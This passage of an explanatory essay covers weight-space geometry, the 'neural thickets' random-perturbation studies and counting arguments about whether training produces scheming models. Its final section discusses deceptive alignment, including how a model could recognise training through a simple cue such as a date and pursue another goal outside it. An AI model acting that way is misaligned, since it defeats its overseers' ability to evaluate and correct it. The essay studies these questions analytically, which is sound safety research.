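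A bad initial scale can have the same effect in a deep network. If each weight in a 50-layer ReLU network starts at half its proper size, every layer halves the signal, and the slopes shrink to about $10^{-15}$ of their normal size. Learning can also stop early when the initial weights are too large, as it did in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

For some tasks, the slope is not useful anywhere near the starting weights. A very small change to the weights usually changes none of a classifier's answers, so the slope of its accuracy is zero almost everywhere. Engineers instead train the classifier on a loss that also changes when its probabilities change slightly.

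Reinforcement learning has a similar problem when a task is too hard. In the version that Kulkarni and colleagues used, a model attempts each problem four times, and training compares each attempt with the average of the four. If all four fail, none is better than average and the gradient is zero. A model that solves 1% of problems fails all four attempts about 96% of the time. In the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models, between 83% and 97% of the groups of four attempts gave no gradient early in training, which may be one reason those models improved so little.

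## Are good settings common around pretrained weights?

Good settings are common around the weights of a large pretrained language model. Adding random noise to these weights often raises the model's score on a given task, so guess and check is a workable way to adapt the model, though it is hopeless for training one from scratch. Researchers disagree about what the improvement consists of, because they can get much of it without changing the weights.

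### How often noise helps

In *Neural Thickets*, Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola defined the solution density, which is the share of random changes to a model's weights that raise its score on a task by at least a margin $m$:

$$\delta(m) = \Pr\left[\,s(\theta+\epsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\,\right], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\theta$ is the pretrained setting, $s$ is the score, and $\epsilon$ adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. The experiments used $\sigma = 0.005$ and chat models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The density rose with model size at each of several margins, including 5%. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the share of 500 noisy versions that matched or beat the original's score rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers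 to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

Noise can often meet a margin of zero by chance, without making the model any better. Suppose noise changes the outcome on 20 of 200 questions, and each of the 20 is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The noisy version would match or beat the original 59% of the time, but gain five points or more only 2% of the time. So the 64% and 60% don't show by themselves that typical noise improves a model. The densities at larger margins are better evidence.

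The noise level also complicates the comparison between model sizes. Huanran Chen and colleagues found that noise of 0.005 cut Qwen2.5-7B's coding score by about half. Larger models keep their scores steady under more noise than smaller ones do, so some of the rise in density with size probably reflects this tolerance rather than a greater number of improvements nearby.

Gan and Isola also asked whether the same changes help on every task. They scored 500 noisy versions of each model on seven tasks in maths, programming, story ordering and chemistry, and ranked the versions on each task. They measured specialisation as one minus the average correlation between the rankings. This measure is 0 if the same versions do best on every task and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. They conclude that the improved settings are specialists, because the measure rose with model size and the versions that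 gained most on one task tended to do worse on others.

Unrelated rankings can also arise by chance. If the noisy versions of a large model hardly differ in ability, their order on each task is random and the measure is near 1. In a small model, damaging noise lowers scores on all tasks together, so the rankings agree. The measure could therefore rise with size even if no version were a real specialist.

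### A small network that continues curves

To find out what creates such a neighbourhood, Gan and Isola trained a small network to predict the next value of a curve from the values just before it. They then drew 1,000 sets of noise with standard deviation 0.002 and checked whether any noisy version would continue a particular straight line correctly. The result depended on the pretraining:

- With no pretraining, the noise hardly changed the predictions. Larger noise did change them, but still gave no good continuation. Gan and Isola call this the needle-in-a-haystack regime.
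- After pretraining on a mixture of lines, waves, steps and other shapes, the noisy versions continued the line in many different ways, and the best ones followed it closely. This is the thicket regime.
- After pretraining on lines alone, the original network was already almost perfect, so noise had nothing to improve. This is the plateau regime.

A short stretch of curve can fit several of the shapes in the mixture, and small changes to the weights shift the prediction towards one of them. Gan and Isola suspect that varied pretraining matters in language models too, but they leave the question open.

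### Guess, keep fifty, and vote

If good settings are common enough, guessing becomes a training method. Gan and Isola call theirs RandOpt:

1. Draw up to 5,000 sets of random noise, each with a standard deviation of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003, and add each set to the pretrained weights.
2. Run every noisy version on 200 training examples and record its score.
3. Keep the 50 versions with the highest scores.
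4. Give each new question to all 50 and return the most common answer.

No guess depends on the result of another, so a large enough cluster of computers can test them all at once. A run with 2,000 guesses took 3.2 minutes on 200 chips.

Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with three established methods, PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies, giving each the same amount of computing for training. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms that follow gradients. PPO trains a second network to predict how well an answer will score, while GRPO compares several answers to the same question. Like RandOpt, evolution strategies score noisy versions of the model, but they use the scores to adjust the weights slightly and then repeat the process. The table gives some of the results, as percentages. MATH-500 consists of competition problems.

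| Model and task | Original | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 39.9 | 43.2 | 48.4 | 42.6 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, story ordering | 54.7 | 49.0 | 56.3 | 64.5 | 56.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B, Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 |
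| OLMo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 73.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B, chemistry | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 43.0 |

The comparison in the table favors RandOpt, which takes a vote among 50 answers while the other trained models answer once. When evolution strategies also use voting, they beat RandOpt on GSM8K for all six models that Gan and Isola tested. Gan and Isola take RandOpt's success as a sign that the choice of adaptation method matters little once a model has had enough pretraining, and they don't recommend RandOpt over the alternatives.

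The vote takes 50 times as much computation per answer as a single model. To avoid this, Gan and Isola trained a single copy of Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the 50 versions. It scored 84.3% on GSM8K, compared with 79.8% for the original model and 87.1% for the vote.

Much of the improvement on GSM8K comes from better answer formatting. Gan and Isola regraded Qwen2.5-3B with a strict checker that rejected right answers in the wrong format. RandOpt then scored 86.7%. It gained 19.0 points on questions that the original model had solved but formatted wrongly and 12.3 points on questions the original had got wrong, and lost 0.7 points on questions the original had answered correctly. These figures imply that the original scored only about 56% under strict grading. In the table above, the original scored 79.8% and the whole gain is 7.3 points.

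Noise might also help by undoing a habit of underperforming that a model learned in training. Gan and Isola think this is unlikely, partly because RandOpt also improved the base version of OLMo-3-7B, whose training data and methods are public.

### The same gains with frozen weights

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reran the released code on the chat version of OLMo-3-7B and confirmed that RandOpt works. Their final scores were within 3.7 points of the published ones on six tasks and 6.8 points higher on Countdown.

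They then added noise to smaller and smaller parts of the model. On Countdown, noise in all the weights raised the score from 66.6% to 90.8%. A transformer is made up of groups of layers called blocks, and noise in any one block still gave much of that gain. Within the first block, noise in any single component gave at least 85% of the gain.

Finally they left the weights alone. Before a language model produces probabilities, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Dufour and colleagues added a random bias to these scores:

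$$\ell' = \ell + \sigma\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Each version of the model gets one random number per token, drawn once and then used at every step of every answer. One version might lean slightly towards "so" over "but" wherever both would fit. For OLMo-3-7B, $\sigma$ was 2. If the model gives one token a probability of 88% and another 12%, their logits differ by 2, and about a quarter of the random biases reverse the order of the two tokens. The rest of the procedure is the same as in RandOpt, which scores the versions on 200 examples, keeps the best 50 and has them vote.

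On MATH-500, the bias raised the score from 63.3% to 81.3%. Weight noise reached 74.7% with the same 1,000 guesses and 80.7% with 5,000. The most careful comparison gave both methods 5,000 guesses and kept to the original experiment's settings, including a shorter limit on the length of answers. The results for OLMo-3-7B were:

| Task | Original | Weight noise | Output bias | Plain voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
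| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| MATH-500 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| Programming | 62.8 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 73.6 |
| Chemistry | 28.6 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 36.3 |

Across four models and seven tasks, weight noise and output bias were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 cases. The bias did better in three cases and worse in the other three.

The last column is perhaps more damaging, because it shows that plain voting does about as well as RandOpt on three of the five tasks for this model. Plain voting takes 50 answers from the unchanged model, which picks its tokens partly at random, and returns the most common one. Gan and Isola had reported that it scored only 66.8% on Countdown with the same model, compared with 92.0% here. The gap may be due to a different degree of randomness in choosing tokens.

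Voting alone does less well when the model is weak. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 24.9% with plain voting, 33.2% with weight noise and 40.4% with the output bias. Selection helps in such cases, but only if the noise stays the same from one question to the next, so that a version that did well on the 200 examples can do well on new questions for the same reason. Plain sampling draws new randomness at every token, so a lucky answer on one question is no evidence that the next answer will be right.

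Dufour and colleagues also explain why the two kinds of noise resemble each other. A small change to the weights shifts the logits by an amount roughly proportional to the change, wherever in the network it occurs. At noise of 0.001, this linear approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the changes in the model's most probable token. They conclude that weight noise mostly nudges the outputs without changing how the model reasons.

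### What the challenge leaves standing

These results weaken the claims that RandOpt's gains require a neighbourhood full of task experts and that ordinary voting can't match RandOpt. Dufour and colleagues didn't remeasure the solution density, so the finding that it rises with model size stands, and the questions about how to interpret it remain. Their linear approximation doesn't extend to the density measurement, which Gan and Isola made at noise of 0.005. The approximation predicted only 47% of the token changes at noise of 0.004 and 25% at 0.006.

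The success of the output bias shows that a setting can be better without containing any new skill. It doesn't rule out better settings nearby, because if a model's last layer had an added constant for every token, the bias would itself be a small change to the weights.

The evidence for specialists looks weaker. On Countdown, the best noisy version of OLMo-3-7B beat the original by 11 points on the 200 examples used for selection, but by only 2.4 points on new questions. On 200 new questions, the original scored 67.7%, random noisy versions averaged 69.4%, and versions from the top 50 averaged 69.7%. Adding noise therefore raised the average score by 1.7 points, choosing from the top 50 added only 0.3 more, and most of the remaining gain came from the vote.

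Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, and larger ones might benefit from weight noise in ways that an output bias can't reproduce. They also tested an image model with 6.7 billion weights on two collections where the test images differed from the training images. Weight noise improved accuracy on the hardest group of images by at most one point, compared with five or six for the output bias.

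### Why guessing can work in billions of dimensions

Adding random noise to the weights can help, even though a random direction in a space with billions of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any useful one. Gan and Isola point to work by Qiyao Liang and colleagues (2026), who found that a few directions account for most of the improvement in fine-tuning. The other directions are nearly flat, so moving along them does little harm.

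A rough calculation, which is not theirs, shows why this is enough. Let $g$ be the slope of the score at the pretrained weights, and let $C$ be the average loss of score that noise causes through curvature. The score then changes by about $\sigma|g|z - C$, where $z$ is a draw from a standard bell curve. This gives

$$\delta(m) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m + C}{\sigma|g|}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is again the probability that such a draw is below $t$. The number of weights has no direct effect. Suppose $\sigma|g|$ is 3 points. If the noise costs 3 points on average, 16% of random changes raise the score, and 0.4% raise it by at least 5 points. If it costs only half a point, the shares are 43% and 3%. A model that tolerates noise better therefore has a higher solution density, even if the slope is no steeper.

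The formula also shows why making more guesses soon helps very little. The largest of 5,000 draws of $z$ is usually around 3.7, and doubling the number of draws raises it by less than 0.2. But the formula never gives a density above one half, so it can't fully explain the 64% on GSM8K unless ties and lucky answers make up the difference.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer an explanation based on abilities that a model already has. They froze each model and trained one list of numbers per layer, which they added unchanged to the values inside the network for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a standard method of fine-tuning, reached 74.5% with roughly 200 times as many trained numbers. Because the added numbers are the same for every question, only the frozen model can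 distinguish one question from another. An output bias is a particularly simple addition of this kind, so the result fits the findings of Dufour and colleagues.

The push still works when its direction is somewhat off. It typically kept at least 90% of its effect when Gröger and colleagues rotated it by up to 34 degrees, and half when they rotated it by up to 50. They argue that random weight noise sometimes pushes a model into one of these regions, and does so more often when the region is wide.

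To test this, they drew 300 noisy versions of each model, kept the 20 that scored highest, and called a kept version an expert if it still beat the original on new examples. On GSM8K they found experts in 12 of the 18 models, and on average a fifth of the kept versions were experts. They also tried nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or returning the last word of the input, and found experts in 8 models. Across all model-behaviour pairs, the share with an expert rose from 0% in the quarter with the narrowest regions to 17% in the quarter with the widest.

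The trend supports the explanation, but a wide region is not enough, since the search failed in 83% of cases even in the widest quarter. Gröger and colleagues measured width by changing the values inside the network, which isn't the same as measuring volume in weight space.

Their account does explain why pretraining matters, since a push can't switch on an ability that hasn't formed yet. In saved copies of OLMo-2-7B, the push worked for classifying texts after 9 billion tokens of pretraining. On science questions, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most frequent answer until about 105 billion tokens. For arbitrary rules that no model could have learned in pretraining, such as a made-up cipher, a trained push worked as well as LoRA, but the push itself had to store the rule. LoRA also relied less on a constant push for such rules. When Gröger and colleagues kept only the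 part of LoRA's update that was the same for every input, that part retained 74% of the gain, compared with around 90% for behaviours that the model could already produce.

### From fifty settings to one

A vote can do well even if none of its members is much better than the original. To find out whether the neighbourhood contains good individual settings, one has to look for a single model that does well on its own.

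Cendra and colleagues searched for a good setting with Bayesian optimisation, using 200 evaluations per run. This generally matched or beat the best of 1,000 random guesses. On GSM8K, for example, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 61.5% originally, 66.1% with the best random guess and 67.8% with Bayesian optimisation. Ten runs on Countdown with the 3-billion-weight model averaged 19.7%, but one of them found a setting that scored 34.5%. They never found that setting again, even when they searched the same 64 directions.

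On MATH-500, the settings chosen by the search had the highest scores on the selection examples but did worse than the original weights on the test. With only 200 selection examples, a more effective search can find settings that score higher by luck. On GSM8K, using 1,000 selection examples instead of 200 raised both the best and the worst results by about 2.5 points.

Another approach is to merge many guesses. Zhang, Yang and Kasneci (2026), in *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training*, scored 500 noisy versions and averaged the noise of the best ones, counting higher-scoring ones more. They then recalculated the average, favouring versions whose noise pointed the same way as the first average. If the merged model also improved on examples they had set aside, they accepted it and repeated the search around it.

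The merged model scored 50.0% on average over five models and five tasks. The original averaged 41.9%, the best single guess 43.5%, and a vote among 50 guesses 56.3%. The merged model answers each question once, so voting can't explain its gain. This is good evidence that better individual settings lie near the pretrained weights, although finding them took more than blind guessing.

The advantage over a single guess may be smaller than it looks. Zhang and colleagues report that the best of 5,000 guesses improved Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K by only 0.3 points, but Cendra and colleagues measured 4.6 points from 1,000 guesses. Their scores for the vote, PPO and GRPO match those in *Neural Thickets*, so they aren't an independent replication.

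Zhang and colleagues also looked for structure among the successful guesses by repeatedly splitting the best 50 into halves and comparing them. The average directions of the two halves agreed reliably in only 10 of 25 combinations of model and task, but the main directions in which the guesses varied overlapped more than chance would predict in all 25. These results are compatible with those of Dufour and colleagues, who had found no clustering when they compared successful guesses two at a time. Two random directions in so large a space are nearly perpendicular, so a shared component can be too small to detect in pairs but still be detectable in a group.

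### Evolution strategies end up somewhere else

Evolution strategies turn merging into a full training method. At each step, they score $n$ noisy versions of the current weights and move to

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Z_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the noise in version $i$ before scaling, $Z_i$ is how many standard deviations its score lies above the average, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Each step moves the weights towards versions that scored above average and away from those that scored below. On average, it follows the slope of the score without needing backpropagation.

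*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. Evolution strategies, using 30 noisy versions of the model per step for 100 steps, raised its Countdown score from 20.5% to 75.1%, and GRPO raised it to 74.5%. On competition maths, evolution strategies scored 72.4% and GRPO scored 68.8%. On chemistry, GRPO scored 74.9% and evolution strategies scored 68.1%, which rose to 76.5% when they ran for 300 steps.

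Evolution strategies and GRPO reached similar scores but ended up far apart in weight space. Hoy and colleagues trained the model on four tasks in a row with each method and measured its distance from the original after each task. Evolution strategies moved it 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did, in an almost perpendicular direction. Yet accuracy didn't collapse anywhere along the straight line between the two final models.

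Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk. Most directions in weight space have almost no effect on the score, so along them the values of $Z_i$ are unrelated to the noise, and each step adds a little random drift. For a model with $N$ weights, the drift after $T$ steps is about

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{TN}{n}}.$$

This comes to 87 units with $\alpha = 0.00075$, 100 steps, 4 billion weights and 30 versions. The measured distance after the first task was 87.3, while GRPO had moved the model by 1.0. The drift is only about 0.0014 per weight, roughly the amount of random noise that left Qwen2.5-7B's maths score unchanged.

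However, by the end of the fourth task, the model trained with evolution strategies had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the GRPO model had risen to 78.3%. Changing the weights in a direction that doesn't affect the training task can still affect other abilities, so a setting that works on one test may have lost some accuracy on another.

### Two fractions with different reference distributions

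A density of 64% around one language model is compatible with an estimate of one in $10^{360\text{ million}}$ for another, because the two figures use different reference distributions and different definitions of success. Solution density measures how often a small change helps a model that already works. The estimate for Pythia 31M measures how often weights drawn from scratch behave like one particular trained model.

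The hard part is reaching the region around the pretrained weights. Suppose a model's 32 billion weights are initially drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 0.02, and its trained weights have about the same spread. A new draw would land among the settings produced by adding noise with standard deviation 0.005 to the trained weights only about once in $10^{20\text{ billion}}$ tries. Gan and Isola also ran RandOpt on Countdown with models without pretraining, using 3,000 guesses for each, and accuracy stayed near zero at every model size.

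## Can counting weight settings predict what goals a trained model will have?

Researchers could predict a model's goals by counting weight settings only if they knew how much of weight space leads to each goal, and so far they don't. They can't work this out from training scores, because two models may behave identically throughout training and differently afterwards. AI safety researchers worry in particular about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later.

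### The argument from the number of goals

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger explains the argument with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris. Suppose God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants exactly what God wants, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever the Bible says, and Blaise Pascal because he is afraid of hell. Hubinger argues that there is essentially one way to be Jesus, several ways to be Luther, and far more ways to be Pascal, because a Pascal can care about anything, as long as he cares about it in the long run and expects punishment for disobedience.

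In the same way, a model that wants as many paperclips or stamps as possible in the long run has a reason to please its trainers, if it understands that they would otherwise change it. In a report on scheming, Joe Carlsmith (2023) points out that a model that isn't scheming needs a much more specific goal. If training rewards collecting gold coins, such a model has to want the coins, the reward itself, or something that nearly always comes with them.

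Carlsmith hesitates to conclude from the number of scheming goals that training will probably produce a schemer, because training may favour one kind of model over another. If there are ten Chinese restaurants near Bob's home for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants is a poor guide to where he will eat. Even an enormous ratio might not matter much. If there were $2^{100}$ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each step of gradient descent could halve the number of goals still possible, a hundred extra steps would be enough to offset the ratio. A very large training run may have over a million steps.

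That calculation works only if schemers and other models differ in some way that the training steps can act on. By assumption, they do equally well in training, so the loss alone can't separate them. Training would have to favour non-schemers for another reason, such as the extra computation a schemer uses to work out how to behave.

Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a good reason to think training will avoid it. Carlsmith calls this version informal and unprincipled, and it doesn't yield a probability of scheming.

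### Why the same count predicts overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that this kind of reasoning makes a false prediction about ordinary networks. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. With 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, there are about $10^{430{,}100{,}828}$ ways to give every pair an answer. About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ of these get all the training problems right. Of those, about one in $10^{185\text{ million}}$ also gets more than half of the other problems right.

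Trained networks do generalise, but if training were equally likely to find any function that fits the 992 problems, the network would almost certainly fail on new ones. Wider networks also usually generalise better, although by this count they should generalise worse because they can compute more functions. Researchers can deliberately train networks to compute functions that generalise badly, as with the poisoned classifiers in the second section, so training is able to find them.

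Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. But the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle and we draw a random straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

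- If we pick the two ends at random on the circle, the probability is 1/3.
- If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2.
- If we pick the middle of the line at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

The question has no answer until someone specifies how to count the possibilities. The initialisation distribution provides a natural way to count weight settings, but nobody draws a model's goal at random from a list.

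### Counting settings instead of functions

In the discussion below the essay, Hubinger objected that the count should have been over weight settings rather than functions. Short programs leave more bits free, as described in the fourth section, so simple functions can be written in far more ways. A general method usually takes fewer bits than a table of memorised answers, so counting settings favours the general method and doesn't predict overfitting.

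The two ways of counting can give opposite answers even for a single unit with two weights that outputs the sign of $w \cdot x$. Only the direction of the weight vector $w$ affects the output, and if we draw both weights from the same bell curve centred on zero, every direction is equally likely. The unit outputs +1 whenever the angle between $w$ and the input $x$ is less than 90 degrees.

Suppose the only training example is an input at 0 degrees whose correct answer is +1. The weights fit this example if they point anywhere between −90 and 90 degrees. We then test the unit on nine new inputs, at −2, −4 and so on down to −18 degrees, whose correct answers are also +1.

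| Direction of the weights | Functions | Errors on the nine new inputs | Share of the settings that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −90 to 72 degrees | 1 | None | 90% |
| 72 to 90 degrees | 9 | One to nine | 10% |

Each 2-degree slice between 72 and 90 degrees gives a different function, because the answer to one more input changes at each boundary. Nine of the ten functions that fit the training example make mistakes on the new inputs, so the chance of a mistake is 90% if we treat the functions as equally likely. If we pick the weights at random, the chance is 10%.

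But volume doesn't always favour the behaviour we want. If the right answer to all nine new inputs were −1, only the settings in the last slice would get them all right, and they make up 1.1% of the settings that fit. We can't tell whether volume helps without knowing which behaviour the larger region produces.

### How the number of goals cancels out

Counting settings answers the objection about overfitting, but it also changes the argument about goals. In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes explains that counting and simplicity are two ways of looking at the same thing. Many descriptions name a random goal, such as "the goal is aardvark" or "the goal is abacus", but only one reads "the goal is helpfulness". Equivalently, "the goal is" is a shorter description than "the goal is helpfulness", because any random bits that follow it will serve as a goal.

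A short calculation shows what this does to the number of goals. Suppose a model needs $s$ bits for the machinery of scheming, and $k$ more to pick out one of $2^k$ possible goals. If each extra bit halves a model's share of weight space, all the schemers together have a share of

$$2^k \times 2^{-(s+k)} = 2^{-s}.$$

The number of goals has cancelled out. With more possible goals, each one takes more bits to specify and so has a smaller share. If an aligned model needs $a$ bits, including those that describe what its trainers want, then

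$$\frac{\text{volume of schemers}}{\text{volume of aligned models}} = 2^{\,a-s}.$$

For example, schemers take up about a million times as much of weight space as aligned models if $a$ is 50 and $s$ is 30, and about a millionth as much if $a$ is 30 and $s$ is 50. These ratios are the same whether there are a thousand possible goals or $10^{30}$. The rule that each bit halves the volume is an idealisation, since the theory in the fourth section gives only an upper limit on the volume of a complicated function.

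The disagreement is then about whether $a$ or $s$ is larger. Hubinger pictures a model with three parts: knowledge of the world, a method of planning, and an objective. Any capable model needs the first two, so only the objective affects the comparison. An aligned model has to contain a description of what its trainers want, which may be long, while a schemer can have the simplest long-term goal there is. If what the trainers want is complicated enough, $a$ will be larger than $s$. Hubinger doesn't claim that real models are built exactly like this, and accepts that a schemer needs more computation for each answer. Carlsmith says that simplicity here means the length of the code needed to write the algorithm down, and that discussions of simplicity are often too vague about what is being measured.

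Belrose and Pope think training produces many habits that suit particular situations, rather than a planner with a separate slot for its goal. On their view, a "goal" is just our summary of the resulting behaviour. A planner that could serve any goal would have to keep a lot of knowledge that is useless for its present one, so they expect training to produce something more specialised, which would have no slot for random bits to fill. They also argue that a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues, while networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually. Both points suggest that $s$ is large.

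Neither side has measured $a$ or $s$. Belrose and Pope put the chance that future AI systems will start scheming on their own at perhaps 0.1% or less. Justifying a figure that low would take good evidence that scheming is much harder to specify than the behaviour trainers want. Showing that one argument for expecting scheming fails doesn't provide that evidence, and their remarks about habits and gradual functions are too general to provide it.

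### What success on new data can't tell us

The evidence that networks generalise comes mostly from test data that resembles the training data. A schemer would do well on such data too, because it understands the task and has a reason to perform it. It would behave differently only when it saw a chance to pursue its own goal.

A program can behave one way in training and another way elsewhere if it can tell the two apart. When the training and test images are drawn at random from the same set, recognising the training images requires storing information about each one, which takes thousands of bits for 10,000 images. Programs that do this are extremely rare among those that fit the training data. But if a single cue, such as a date, distinguishes training from other situations, detecting it might take only 20 bits. About one program in a million would then contain such a check by chance,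 and it could do almost anything outside training. The failure of the overfitting prediction is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave in situations it can easily tell apart from training.

Trainers can sometimes rule out a wrong goal by changing a small share of the training data. In a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a network learned to play a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The network learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this. A vast number of strange rules must fit both the ordinary and the altered levels, but the network learned the intended one. This is good evidence against the idea that training usually produces some arbitrary goal that happens to fit the training data. It is weaker evidence about schemers, because a capable schemer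 would also collect the coin wherever the trainers put it.

### What researchers would have to measure

To predict a model's goals from the count, researchers would need to take all the settings that behave alike in training, group them by how they behave elsewhere, and compare the total volume of each group. They would also need to know how closely SGD's chance of reaching a group matches that group's share of the volume. Hubinger cites Mingard and colleagues as evidence that the match is fairly close, but the comparisons in the fifth section gave mixed results and involved only small networks.

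In an exchange below *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, one reader imagines listing every setting of the weights of a gigantic language model, and expects only a vanishing fraction of the settings that give a superintelligent AI to give a friendly one. A respondent accepts this as a more reasonable starting point than counting goals, but compares it to counting DNA sequences. Most sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse might not give it legs, yet evolution readily produces animals with legs. A strong enough selection process can reliably find things that are rare in the space it searches. It is unclear whether training selects for friendliness in this way.

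Local volume can separate normal classifiers from poisoned ones, so it sometimes reveals a difference that training scores don't show. But it worked poorly when EleutherAI used it to look for language models with bad goals. The argument also depends on the total volume over all regions, and it seems no one has published a comparison of those totals for two different goals.

The estimates may also be too imprecise. A ratio of $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) between the volumes of schemers and other models would be decisive if training simply followed volume. But for a model the size of Pythia 31M, that ratio would only change a probability of one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ to one in $10^{359{,}999{,}970}$. Current estimates can be off by millions of digits, though some of the errors might cancel when researchers compare two similar models.

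Researchers could directly measure the relative volumes of two goals that look the same in training by using a simple enough version of the coin game. They could guess many settings of the weights, keep the ones that make the player reach the coin, then move the coin and count how many of those players still go to it. However, networks small enough to guess can't plan to deceive anyone, so the experiment could compare the volumes of simple goals but couldn't measure how many bits scheming requires.

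Another option is to add random noise to a pretrained language model's weights, keep the versions that still pass a set of training tasks, and compare how they behave in other situations. This may better match how developers shape a model's behaviour, since they do much of that work after pretraining. But as the previous section described, small amounts of noise mostly make slight changes to a model's choice of words. A sample of such versions might contain no schemers even if further training could produce one, because training can move the weights in directions that random noise almost never takes.
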